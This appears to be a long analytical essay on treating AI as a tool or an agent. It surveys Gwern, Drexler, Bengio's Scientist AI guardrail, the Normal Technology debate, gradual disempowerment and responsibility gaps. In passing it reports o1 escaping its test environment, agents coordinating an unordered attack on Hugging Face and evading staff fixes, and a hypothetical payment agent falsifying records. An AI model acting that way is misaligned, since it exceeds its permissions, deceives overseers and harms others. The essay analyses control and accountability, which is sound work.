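In an essay first published in 2016, Gwern argues that people will prefer agents even if tools are safer. One of his two arguments, an economic one, is that people want a task done more than they want good advice on how to do it. As machines get faster, any step left to a person takes up more of the total time, so the gain from removing that person grows. If human supervision accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed.

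Human help can also become a source of error. In chess tournaments that let players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked from the moves that programs suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

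Gwern also argues that choosing actions improves learning itself. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. He adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always decline to act, and will do better wherever acting helps.

The proof covers only the best that an agent can do, and Gwern notes that it assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. A hospital choosing a system would also care about the worst the system can do, and a system that can take more actions can make more kinds of mistake. Many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of an image to examine closely, take place inside the computation, so a system could make them and still leave every action in the outside world to people.

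*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could lead to an agent without anyone planning it. Someone asks a tool for the most efficient way to reach a goal. The AI itself is one of her most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. She can refuse, but the better the AI is, the better that advice becomes. Karnofsky thought society should use security measures to stop people who might choose an agent to get ahead of their rivals, which implies that a safe design will not be enough on its own.

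*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It piece that accompanies the book Soares co-wrote, argues that developers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that training systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven and more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the economic argument, at least for programming. Claude came to lead a growing share of the company's research, and human review became the bottleneck for code, as Gwern would have expected. But people still set the tasks. The company's figures also cover only how it uses its models, so they cannot show whether agents learn better than tools.

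Companies sometimes give up speed for safety, as OpenAI did with its pause in September, although that pause followed incidents rather than customer requests for a tamer product. Companies face economic pressure to build agents, but they can resist it for a time, and laws could help them resist it for longer.

Karnofsky's prediction was half right. The first popular chatbots only returned text, and calculating can still be separated from acting, as he said. But that separation also makes it easy for developers to turn a tool into an agent by running the model in a loop.

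### What people lose when a machine chooses

If agents are cheaper and faster, safety is one reason to pay for tools instead. The philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas offer another, which would apply even if agents were perfectly safe. As Margaryan reports, they argue that developers should build AI as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people live well partly by reasoning and choosing for themselves.

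Suppose a town council lets an AI agent settle its budget. The budget may be better than the one the councillors would have agreed on, but the residents and their representatives will not have argued over whether to repair the library or the swimming pool. On an Aristotelian view, missing that argument is a real loss, even if the agent's figures are all correct.

The argument is weaker for chores. Few people flourish by matching invoices to receipts, and a nurse who hands her paperwork to an agent has more time to use her judgement with patients. So the argument favours tools for decisions that shape people's shared lives, and allows agents elsewhere. People would still have to decide which tasks count as chores, and a company that sells agents would benefit from counting more of them.

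### Many limited services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to avoid building a single powerful agent. In a 2019 report he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular job with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose shapes, another calculate the loads and a third look for faults, and an engineer would choose among the results. Some of these services would plan, so they might be agents in a limited sense, but their goals would end with the job. Drexler argued that, together, these services could do almost anything a general agent could, including developing new AI.

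The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also started with separate, limited tasks but ended up working together. Developers must therefore control how systems communicate as well as limit each system's task. The economic argument applies here too, because someone has to pass work between services, and an agent could do this faster than an engineer.

Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post itself treats tools as likely parts of safe AI, but warns that anyone able to build a safe advanced system could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent.

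### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to change how developers train AI systems. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written in September 2026, he blames the agents' behaviour on their training. Models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and developers then reward them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Bengio says such a system "seeks" things only in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, so his explanation does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

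In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. It would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If a doctor asked whether a new drug harms people with kidney disease, she would get a probability and the claims it rests on, and she could ask for the reasons behind each claim. The system would have no goal that depended on whether she prescribed the drug.

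Scientists could use it to speed up their research, including research into safer AI. It could also serve as a guardrail, checking an agent's proposed actions and blocking those that are too risky. And it could help people choose experiments by predicting what each would reveal. This partly answers Gwern's argument about learning, since people could run the most informative experiment without giving the system a goal.

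LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, divides agency into three parts: the actions a system can take, how goal-directed it is, and its intelligence. It plans to limit the first two and increase the third. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might achieve this.

One proposal would first change the training data. If a drug company announced that its product was safe, the data would say "the company claimed that the drug is safe", with the source and date. The system would then have to work out what best explains the claim. The drug may be safe, or the company may have wanted to sell more of it. Similarly, the system would treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about what people write, rather than learn to continue the story as though the plea were its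 own.

The other change is to how developers reward the system. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail. Publishing the forecast could start a run on the bank and make it come true. If developers rewarded the system for forecasts that came true after publication, it could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues propose "consequence-invariant" training, which uses only a fixed set of past data and never rewards or selects the system for what happens after people use its answers. The system could still predict that publishing a forecast would start a run. This training counts against the system being an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would produce the same predictor even if the system's answers affected the world differently.

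Before releasing an answer, the full system would estimate the chance of a specified harm if it gave the answer (p) and if it withheld it (q). It would withhold the answer if releasing it raised the odds of harm by more than a limit (a):

```
log( p / (1 - p) )  -  log( q / (1 - q) )  >  a
```

For example, if answering raises the chance of harm from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the left side is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). With a limit of 2, the system would not answer.

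### How strong is the proof?

A guardrail would not help if training had produced a predictor that underestimated harm whenever it mattered. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of this:

```
chance that training yields a dangerous predictor  <=  C x R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both R and C should be small, but they do not measure them in a trained system.

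They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. To help someone build a weapon undetected, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger of buying the materials, making the weapon and transporting it, and keep its answers consistent with one another. Random errors would rarely be coordinated in this way. But a random predictor is also very unlikely to be good at medicine, and training still produces predictors that are. The argument therefore depends mostly on C, and on whether training for accuracy could also favour a hidden pattern of dangerous errors.

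Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that an AI trained to make predictions would learn to make harmful errors. Training never rewards the harm itself, and it penalises such errors because they make predictions less accurate. They accept that goal-seeking could still arise inside the network and affect only the answers that matter for safety, and that the network's stated explanations might not reveal this. They think this would be rare, but experiments will have to show whether it is.

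The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors working together or agents built around the predictor. It compares the predictor with the best conclusions one could draw from the data, so both could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that labels the training data must do, but they have not supplied a finished method for doing it.

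The 2025 proposal acknowledges that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, and feeding the results back into it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is itself researching agentic extensions, in which separate, auditable code would take the actions. So even if the predictor never develops goals, it may become part of systems that pursue them.

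As a guardrail, Scientist AI would review agents' actions in place of people, and at a machine's speed. It would suit the market better than Karnofsky's design because customers could keep their agents. But it would have to judge a very large number of actions quickly and cheaply, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

NVIDIA donated computing resources to the project in July 2026, according to LawZero (2026). In September the Canadian and German governments promised about 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its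 first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic account from a book of ideas for 2027. For now, Scientist AI is a research programme with no product for outsiders to test.

### Training a model to call itself a tool

A developer could also train an ordinary language model to describe itself as a tool. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple thinks this is dangerous. He said on the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* that when developers train models to present themselves as having no internal states, "we're actually training them to lie to us and lie to themselves." He argued that models this capable must have developed their own opinions. He believes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is deceptive when it says it has no preferences, and that Claude is more trustworthy because Anthropic trains it more like a creature.

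His argument doesn't require models to be conscious. A model has a preference in a minimal, behavioural sense if it reliably picks one kind of task over another when either would do. If such a model denies having any preferences, its denial is false in that sense. Developers who reward the denial are teaching the model to give false reports about itself, and it might learn to give false reports on other subjects too. That it would do so is a guess about how training generalises, though researchers could test it.

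A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it is a tool. It has learned from human writing about opinions and feelings, so it can fluently claim or deny having preferences. Training it to talk like a creature could produce false reports, as could training it to talk like a tool. To train for accuracy instead, researchers could offer a model many choices between tasks, ask it to predict its own choices, and reward correct predictions, whether or not they make it sound like a tool.

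People have practical reasons to keep calling chatbots tools when talking to their users. The word can remind a lonely teenager that a chatbot is no substitute for a friend. Parents, teachers and companies can tell her this without anyone training the model to make unverified claims about its inner workings.

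## How does the framing change where people see the risk?

What legislators and engineers call AI affects which dangers they prepare for. Those who see it as a tool will mostly look for careless or malicious people, while those who see it as an agent will worry about the goals the system itself pursues. Some writers think this division leaves out structural risk, the harm that can arise from the way many people and institutions adopt AI, even when no single person or system is at fault.

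An article in Lawfare argues that analysts should study structural risk alongside misuse and accidents. Structural risk can arise even when nobody misuses the AI and it doesn't malfunction. Suppose one country uses AI to find another's nuclear submarines. The other country fears losing its ability to retaliate and puts its missiles on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more likely.

These positions are mainly predictions about where harm will come from and recommendations for preventing it. People can agree on how current systems behave and still disagree about both.

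### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known case for treating AI as a controllable tool. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

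They separate a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model that can write a flawless payment order is capable, but it has no power over anyone's money until someone connects it to a bank account. On this account, people would lose control of AI in two steps:

```
             step 1             step 2
CAPABILITY  -------->  POWER  -------->  LOSS OF CONTROL
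```

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable, so they want to limit the power that capable systems get. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone can limit that power for long. They concentrate on aligning AI, so that a powerful system would not act against people.

Engineers already know many ways to limit a system's power. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a safety limit. Stock markets had circuit breakers before the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators added new ones afterward. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, or that a less careful competitor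 would win.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats most AI risks as old problems. Companies may race to release unsafe products, but American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did the same, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost of poor safety. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo got ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. The paper acknowledges that social media is a less encouraging precedent, because it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation system has caused. It also excludes military AI from its analysis, although races there may be the hardest to stop.

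They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. When a model writes a persuasive email, it cannot distinguish a company writing to customers from a fraudster writing to victims. Making the model refuse would also block honest users. Email filters, staff training and browsers that block fake websites work no matter who wrote the message. Against biological weapons, they would similarly control dangerous materials and screen orders for them. This approach is strongest where defenders can learn from many small attacks, as they have with email fraud. It is less reassuring where the first successful attack could kill a great many people.

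"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The paper treats systems that only pretend to be aligned as an engineering problem, though an important one.

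Their general remedy is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They would build it through early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and wide access to AI for people who defend computer networks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations. If most products relied on one company's model, a single flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Windows. But they concede that releasing models openly, which promotes resilience against ordinary harms, would make a superintelligence harder to contain. The right policy on open models therefore depends partly on which prediction is correct.

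### If the danger is in the system

The AI Futures Project, a research group, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. Several of its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens. Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), accepts that limits on power can work while AI is no more capable than people, but argues that they would fail against AI that is much more capable.

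One analogy compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A company can protect itself from most criminals with good passwords and spam filters, because it knows its spam filter is not plotting against it. An intelligence agency cannot assume this about its staff, so however good its computer security is, it also has to check whether its employees work for the enemy. That check corresponds to alignment.

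The group also doubts that companies will be as careful as the paperclip example assumes. In 2025 the social media platform X updated its chatbot Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it offline, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Grok's failure was obvious and did fairly little harm, so one could still argue that companies would be more careful with a power station. But it shows that a system can soon return to use after failing in a minor role.

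The two sides also disagree about what makes a risk "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk of misalignment with nuclear war, where they think the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent. It also notes that in early March 2020 some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

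Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a speculative risk is an argument against waiting. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled that out, but nobody would have advised ignoring the asteroid until then. Narayanan and Kapoor do not advise ignoring misalignment either. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, and Narayanan told Mounk in a 2026 interview that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about". The practical disagreement is over whether to take costly measures before the research is finished.

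Bengio's proposal for a predictor without goals is one such measure, since he regards the pursuit of goals as the source of the danger. Others want stricter tests before release or more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Evaluators inside a company could find problems that a test before release would reveal too late, such as an attack by a model still in development. Coordination on pace is harder to enforce, since a company that breaks the agreement could gain an advantage over the others.

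### Answers, agreement and the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They thought the two sides disagreed about which questions mattered, so they did not reply point by point. The AI Futures Project's main question is whether AI will improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the important limits on AI lie outside it, in laws, organisations and access to the world, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did manage to improve itself.

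External limits work only while people maintain them, and a sufficiently persuasive system might persuade people to remove them. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project saw no reason to think that human ability is the limit. Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that a model with some personal information about its opponents was usually more persuasive than people in online debates. That does not refute the prediction, because changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting a security officer to give up a password.

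In November 2025 both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as "possibly misaligned", and that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also supported independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI able to do virtually everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Their opponents accepted that AI would be fairly normal until such AI arrived. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and about whether controls other than alignment would still work once AI surpassed people.

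Some of the predictions they shared already look doubtful. They expected that before that point AI would work mostly as a tool and would not operate by itself for long periods, and they did not expect it to discover new science independently by early 2029. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents spent days coordinating an attack that nobody had ordered. Models have also proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, though it is debatable whether that is science and how independent it was.

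In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a response to that attack and others, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known controls would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. But they also write that their views have changed and that controlling agents is "not a solved problem". The evidence supports both claims. OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on those tests, but its agents had also got around its staff's earlier repairs.

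The incident is harder to reconcile with another part of the thesis, the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released, and they did the damage during a test. One could reply that OpenAI in effect deployed the model when it placed thousands of agents on a network with a way out. In that case, laws that cover only products on sale would apply too late.

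Critics have also attacked the word "normal". In *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (*Prospect*, 2025), Ethan Zuckerman replied that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. This is a fair description of large models, but a spending limit on an AI system works even if nobody understands the system. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk about AI in education, Watters objected to the rhetoric of the phrase. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell predicted that the phrase would lead to "constructive misinterpretation", and noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

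### If the danger is in institutions

From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California worked on a machine to harvest tomatoes and bred tougher tomatoes that could survive it. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) reports that the machines cost more than $50,000 each, so only large farms could use them profitably. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The machines worked as intended, and Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers.

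Neither a safety test on the harvester nor a search for malicious users would have revealed a problem. Winner compared new technologies to laws because both can set the conditions people live under for generations. He wanted people to discuss choices about technology with similar care, and early, because equipment, investment and habit soon make them hard to reverse.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger danger of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

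1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI can take over more and more of this work. Companies and countries that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
3. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
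5. People could eventually lose the power to reverse this, although no AI system ever seized it.

States funded by oil are a partial precedent for step 3, because a government that does not need taxes from its citizens can often ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions and strengthening democratic control. Aligning each system with its owner would not be enough, because every owner might still have a reason to replace people.

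Steps 2 and 3 are the most open to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into jobs that involve specifying and supervising what AI does, in which case institutions would still depend on them. People who lose their jobs also keep their votes, and could use them to tax or restrict AI while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition between countries would put any country that did this at a disadvantage. But their argument is a forecast, and present evidence can at most support its early steps.

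Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this concern. One of Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference reads "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", and their essay ranks inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power above catastrophic misalignment. But they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an Indian Express opinion piece on the July incident, goes further and argues that calling programs "agents" distracts people from who owns AI. Ownership affects who profits and who sets the rules, but it does not explain why the programs attacked another company, so Hugging Face would still need someone to investigate their behaviour.

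### Are tools neutral?

People often say that tools are neutral and that only their users do harm. The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) defended the neutrality of tools in an essay whose title begins *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, arguing that artifacts do not contain values. One of his targets was Winner's story about Robert Moses, the official who built parkways on Long Island. According to Winner, Moses made the bridges over them too low for buses, which kept poor and Black people away from a public beach. Pitt replied that someone inspecting such a bridge can find stone and measure its height but will not find a value, and that any prejudice the bridge served was Moses's own.

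Historians have questioned the story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway. But a bridge too low for a bus stops the bus whatever its builder intended. A design can make some uses easier than others, and people can measure this without deciding whether objects contain values. Suppose a company sells two programs that copy voices equally well. One requires the speaker to read out a sentence giving consent, while the other accepts any recording from the internet. A fraudster will find the second much more useful.

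Pitt could accept all of this and say that the values belong to the designers. But then the slogan no longer supports the claim that only users do harm, because designers and sellers are people too, and someone chose to leave out the consent check. With AI, designers also influence what a system does when its user hasn't specified a method. If they reward a model for finishing tasks by any method that works, it may use a harmful one that its user never requested.

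### What the words "tool" and "agent" do not prove

Even if AI is a tool, people may not be able to control it the way they control a hammer, which they can put down. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Its author chooses its purpose, and it is not an agent under the causal test, because it follows the same rule whatever its effects. But once it has spread to thousands of other people's machines, as the Morris worm did in 1988, its author cannot call it back.

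If an escaped worm is no longer a tool because nobody is using it, then control is part of the definition of a tool. One would then have to show that people can control an AI system before calling it a tool, so calling it one could not be evidence that they can.

Even if AI is a tool, people can control it only if someone notices a problem in time, is able to stop every copy, and has both the authority and a reason to do so. A company that would lose a million pounds a day by switching off its software may hesitate even though the switch works.

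People can control some agents, so calling AI an agent does not show that it is beyond human control. A sheepdog chooses its own path around the flock but turns when the shepherd whistles. Employers can also control most employees. A shop manager cannot watch her staff every minute, and they have goals of their own, but wages, stock checks and the law usually keep theft within limits. Control sometimes even depends on the agent's judgement. For example, trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command that would lead their owners into traffic.

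The conclusion that an AI agent is uncontrollable requires three further premises: its goals conflict with what people want, it can get around their safeguards, and it can either do so before they respond or gain enough power to resist them. These premises are more plausible for AI than for employees, who sleep, fear prison and cannot copy themselves. Employees also disagree with one another, and in a group of 700 people planning a break-in, someone would probably have told the police. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

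The comparison with employees also does not show that limits on power are enough. Employers hire honest people when they can, and they rely on that honesty wherever they cannot check. A manager would need far more cameras if all her staff wanted to steal from her.

### When an agent pays the wrong people

Suppose a building firm connects an AI agent to its email, order records and bank. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and pays the suppliers. Over five days it makes 40 payments, totalling £240,000, to accounts that do not belong to the suppliers. The firm finds out when a supplier rings to ask for its money.

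An investigator who takes Narayanan and Kapoor's view would begin with the agent's permissions and ask why it could pay a new account with no limit or delay. She would also check whether a fraudster had sent forged invoices, which fool human clerks as well. She might let the agent pay only accounts that a person had confirmed by telephone. If the firm needed something faster, she could cap payments to new accounts at £10,000 a day and hold each payment for 24 hours so that staff could cancel it. The cap alone would have kept the loss to £50,000. These measures help whether the cause was fraud, a mistake or a goal the agent was pursuing, as long as the agent cannot get around them. An agent with access to email might, for example, persuade a bookkeeper to raise the cap.

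An investigator who sees the danger in the system would want to know what the agent was trying to achieve. Perhaps the firm had told it to clear every unpaid invoice by Friday, and it guessed at account details when the records did not match. She could rerun the week on a copy of the system with a fake bank, first with the deadline and then without it. She could also try letting the agent mark an invoice as "cannot match" without counting this as a failure. If the wrong payments stopped, the target had probably caused them. She would also check whether the agent had recorded its guesses as confirmed details. If it had, she would tell the developer, because the same model might falsify records at other firms, which a cap on this firm's payments would not prevent. The developer could then retrain the model and test it on impossible tasks before releasing it again.

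An investigator concerned with institutions would ask why nobody at the firm had noticed for five days. She might learn that the firm had dismissed the bookkeeper who used to check payments, because its rivals had done the same and were charging less. She would ask banks whether other customers of the same AI company had lost money that week. Her remedies would apply to the whole industry. Banks could refuse a payment when the name on the account does not match the payee's, and firms could report such errors to a shared register. A regulator could require a second check for large payments, so that no firm lost business by keeping one. Firms might also need to keep some staff who can still do the job by hand.

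All three investigators could be right about the same loss. A fraudster may have sent the forged invoices, the agent may have ignored the mismatched details to meet its deadline, and the person who would have spotted the mismatch may have lost her job in the spring. But different people would have to carry out their remedies. The firm can cap payments the same afternoon, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the firm cannot stop its rivals from dismissing their bookkeepers.

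## Who is responsible when an AI system does harm?

The building firm, the developer and the banks can all help prevent another £240,000 loss without deciding who is to blame for this one. Philosophers usually hold that someone is to blame for a harm only if she had some control over what happened and knew what she was doing, or could have found out. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or through ignorance. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition. If she had ignored a warning light for a month, she would be to blame even though she could not stop the car, because she could have had the brakes repaired.

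Being to blame for damage is also different from owing money for it. A woman whose tree falls on her neighbour's car may think she ought to pay for the damage, even if nobody could have known the tree was rotten.

### Machines their makers cannot predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People traditionally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. If a lathe throws a piece of metal across a workshop, either the manufacturer built it badly or the operator used it wrongly. A programmer who writes every instruction is in much the same position as the lathe's manufacturer. But if a machine goes on learning after its developer sells it, its behaviour depends on events she never sees.

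Matthias concluded that the maker and operator of such a machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so they cannot fairly be blamed or held liable. Unless society stopped using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, it would face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, in which the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

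One of the systems Matthias cites used neural networks to identify lung cancer cells. Suppose a hospital uses a similar program that keeps learning from new scans, and after a year it misses a tumour it would have found when new. The developer never saw those scans, and the doctor had no way of noticing that the program had changed. Neither intended the mistake or could have predicted it.

The argument is weak where it moves from being unable to predict a harm to not being to blame for it. A dog's owner cannot predict when it will bite or whom, but she knows that dogs bite, and that is enough to make her responsible for keeping it on a lead. Similarly, the hospital's developer could not predict this particular error, but she knew that a program that keeps learning can get worse, and she could have arranged for the hospital to test it every month on scans with known results. In July, OpenAI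 could not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but its staff had already seen signs that the agents were breaking out of their test environments.

The argument also fits most current language models less well than it fits the hospital's program. These models usually stay fixed after training, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use, though she cannot test every situation in which they will use it. If she tests carefully and warns customers about what she finds, and the model then causes a kind of harm that nobody had seen before, there may be no one to blame. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, but this is harder to accept when a machine selected the harmful action, because there seems to be a culprit. The philosopher John Danaher has called the unsatisfied wish to punish someone a "retribution gap".

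### A robot that kills prisoners

When Sparrow (2007) wrote *Killer Robots*, the United States Army hoped to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither its sensors nor its orders are at fault, and it attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, so Sparrow asked who should stand trial for the aircraft's attack.

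Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers built the aircraft to make its own choices, and if they warned the army that the aircraft might choose badly, the army accepted the risk. The officer ordered the mission but did not choose these victims and could not have controlled the choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, had thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines.

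Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think that a person of high enough standing could volunteer for this, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general would agree in advance to answer for whatever the aircraft did, even if nothing else connected her to its actions. This would give her a strong reason to study the test results before she signed. It would also risk punishing her for a massacre she neither ordered nor expected, though one could reply that she would be punished for gambling with other people's lives.

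*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument depends on an incoherent idea, that a machine could make genuine decisions but not be responsible for them. The idea is not obviously incoherent, since a ten-year-old with a rifle decides whom to shoot, yet few people would hold him fully responsible. Sparrow himself compares the robots to child soldiers, but the comparison also weakens his argument, because people readily blame the adults who gave the child a rifle.

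### Does the word "tool" close the gap?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson hold that AI systems are artifacts and that people remain responsible for them. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Johnson argued that technology does not create a responsibility gap by itself, because people choose whether to release a system that nobody understands and set the rules about who answers for it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson argued that people are wholly responsible for robots because they design, make, own and operate them. By "slaves" she meant things that people own, and she wanted developers to build robots so that this was obvious and nobody could shift the blame to a machine.

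As a description, "AI is a tool" means that a person, rather than the system, selects the system's actions. That person would be the obvious one to ask about the harm. But the description is false of a coding agent that chooses its own commands, so calling the agent a tool does not show that anyone controlled or foresaw what it did. Anyone who uses the label to prove that there is no gap in responsibility is assuming what they need to prove.

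As a prescription, "treat AI as a tool" means that people should always answer for what it does. That could close the responsibility gap, but only if someone decides which people. The developer trained the building firm's payment agent, the manager set its deadline, the owner dismissed the bookkeeper, and a fraudster may have sent the invoices. Saying that responsibility stays with people doesn't settle which of them should answer for the harm. An owner can also be responsible for something that isn't considered a tool. Dog owners, for example, have to keep their dogs under control.

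In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. He treats responsibility as several practices, including judging what an act reveals about someone, asking that person to justify it and imposing sanctions. When one of these is inappropriate, others may still be appropriate. After the missed tumour, for example, the patient can demand an explanation from the hospital, and a regulator can order it to withdraw the program. Tigard is right that people can do more than blame someone, but these other responses may not satisfy a patient who wants to know who wronged her.

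In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps. The table applies their division to the hospital and gives a suggested remedy for each gap.

| Gap | What is missing | At the hospital | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Developer, doctor and manager all took reasonable care | Agree in advance who answers for the program's errors |
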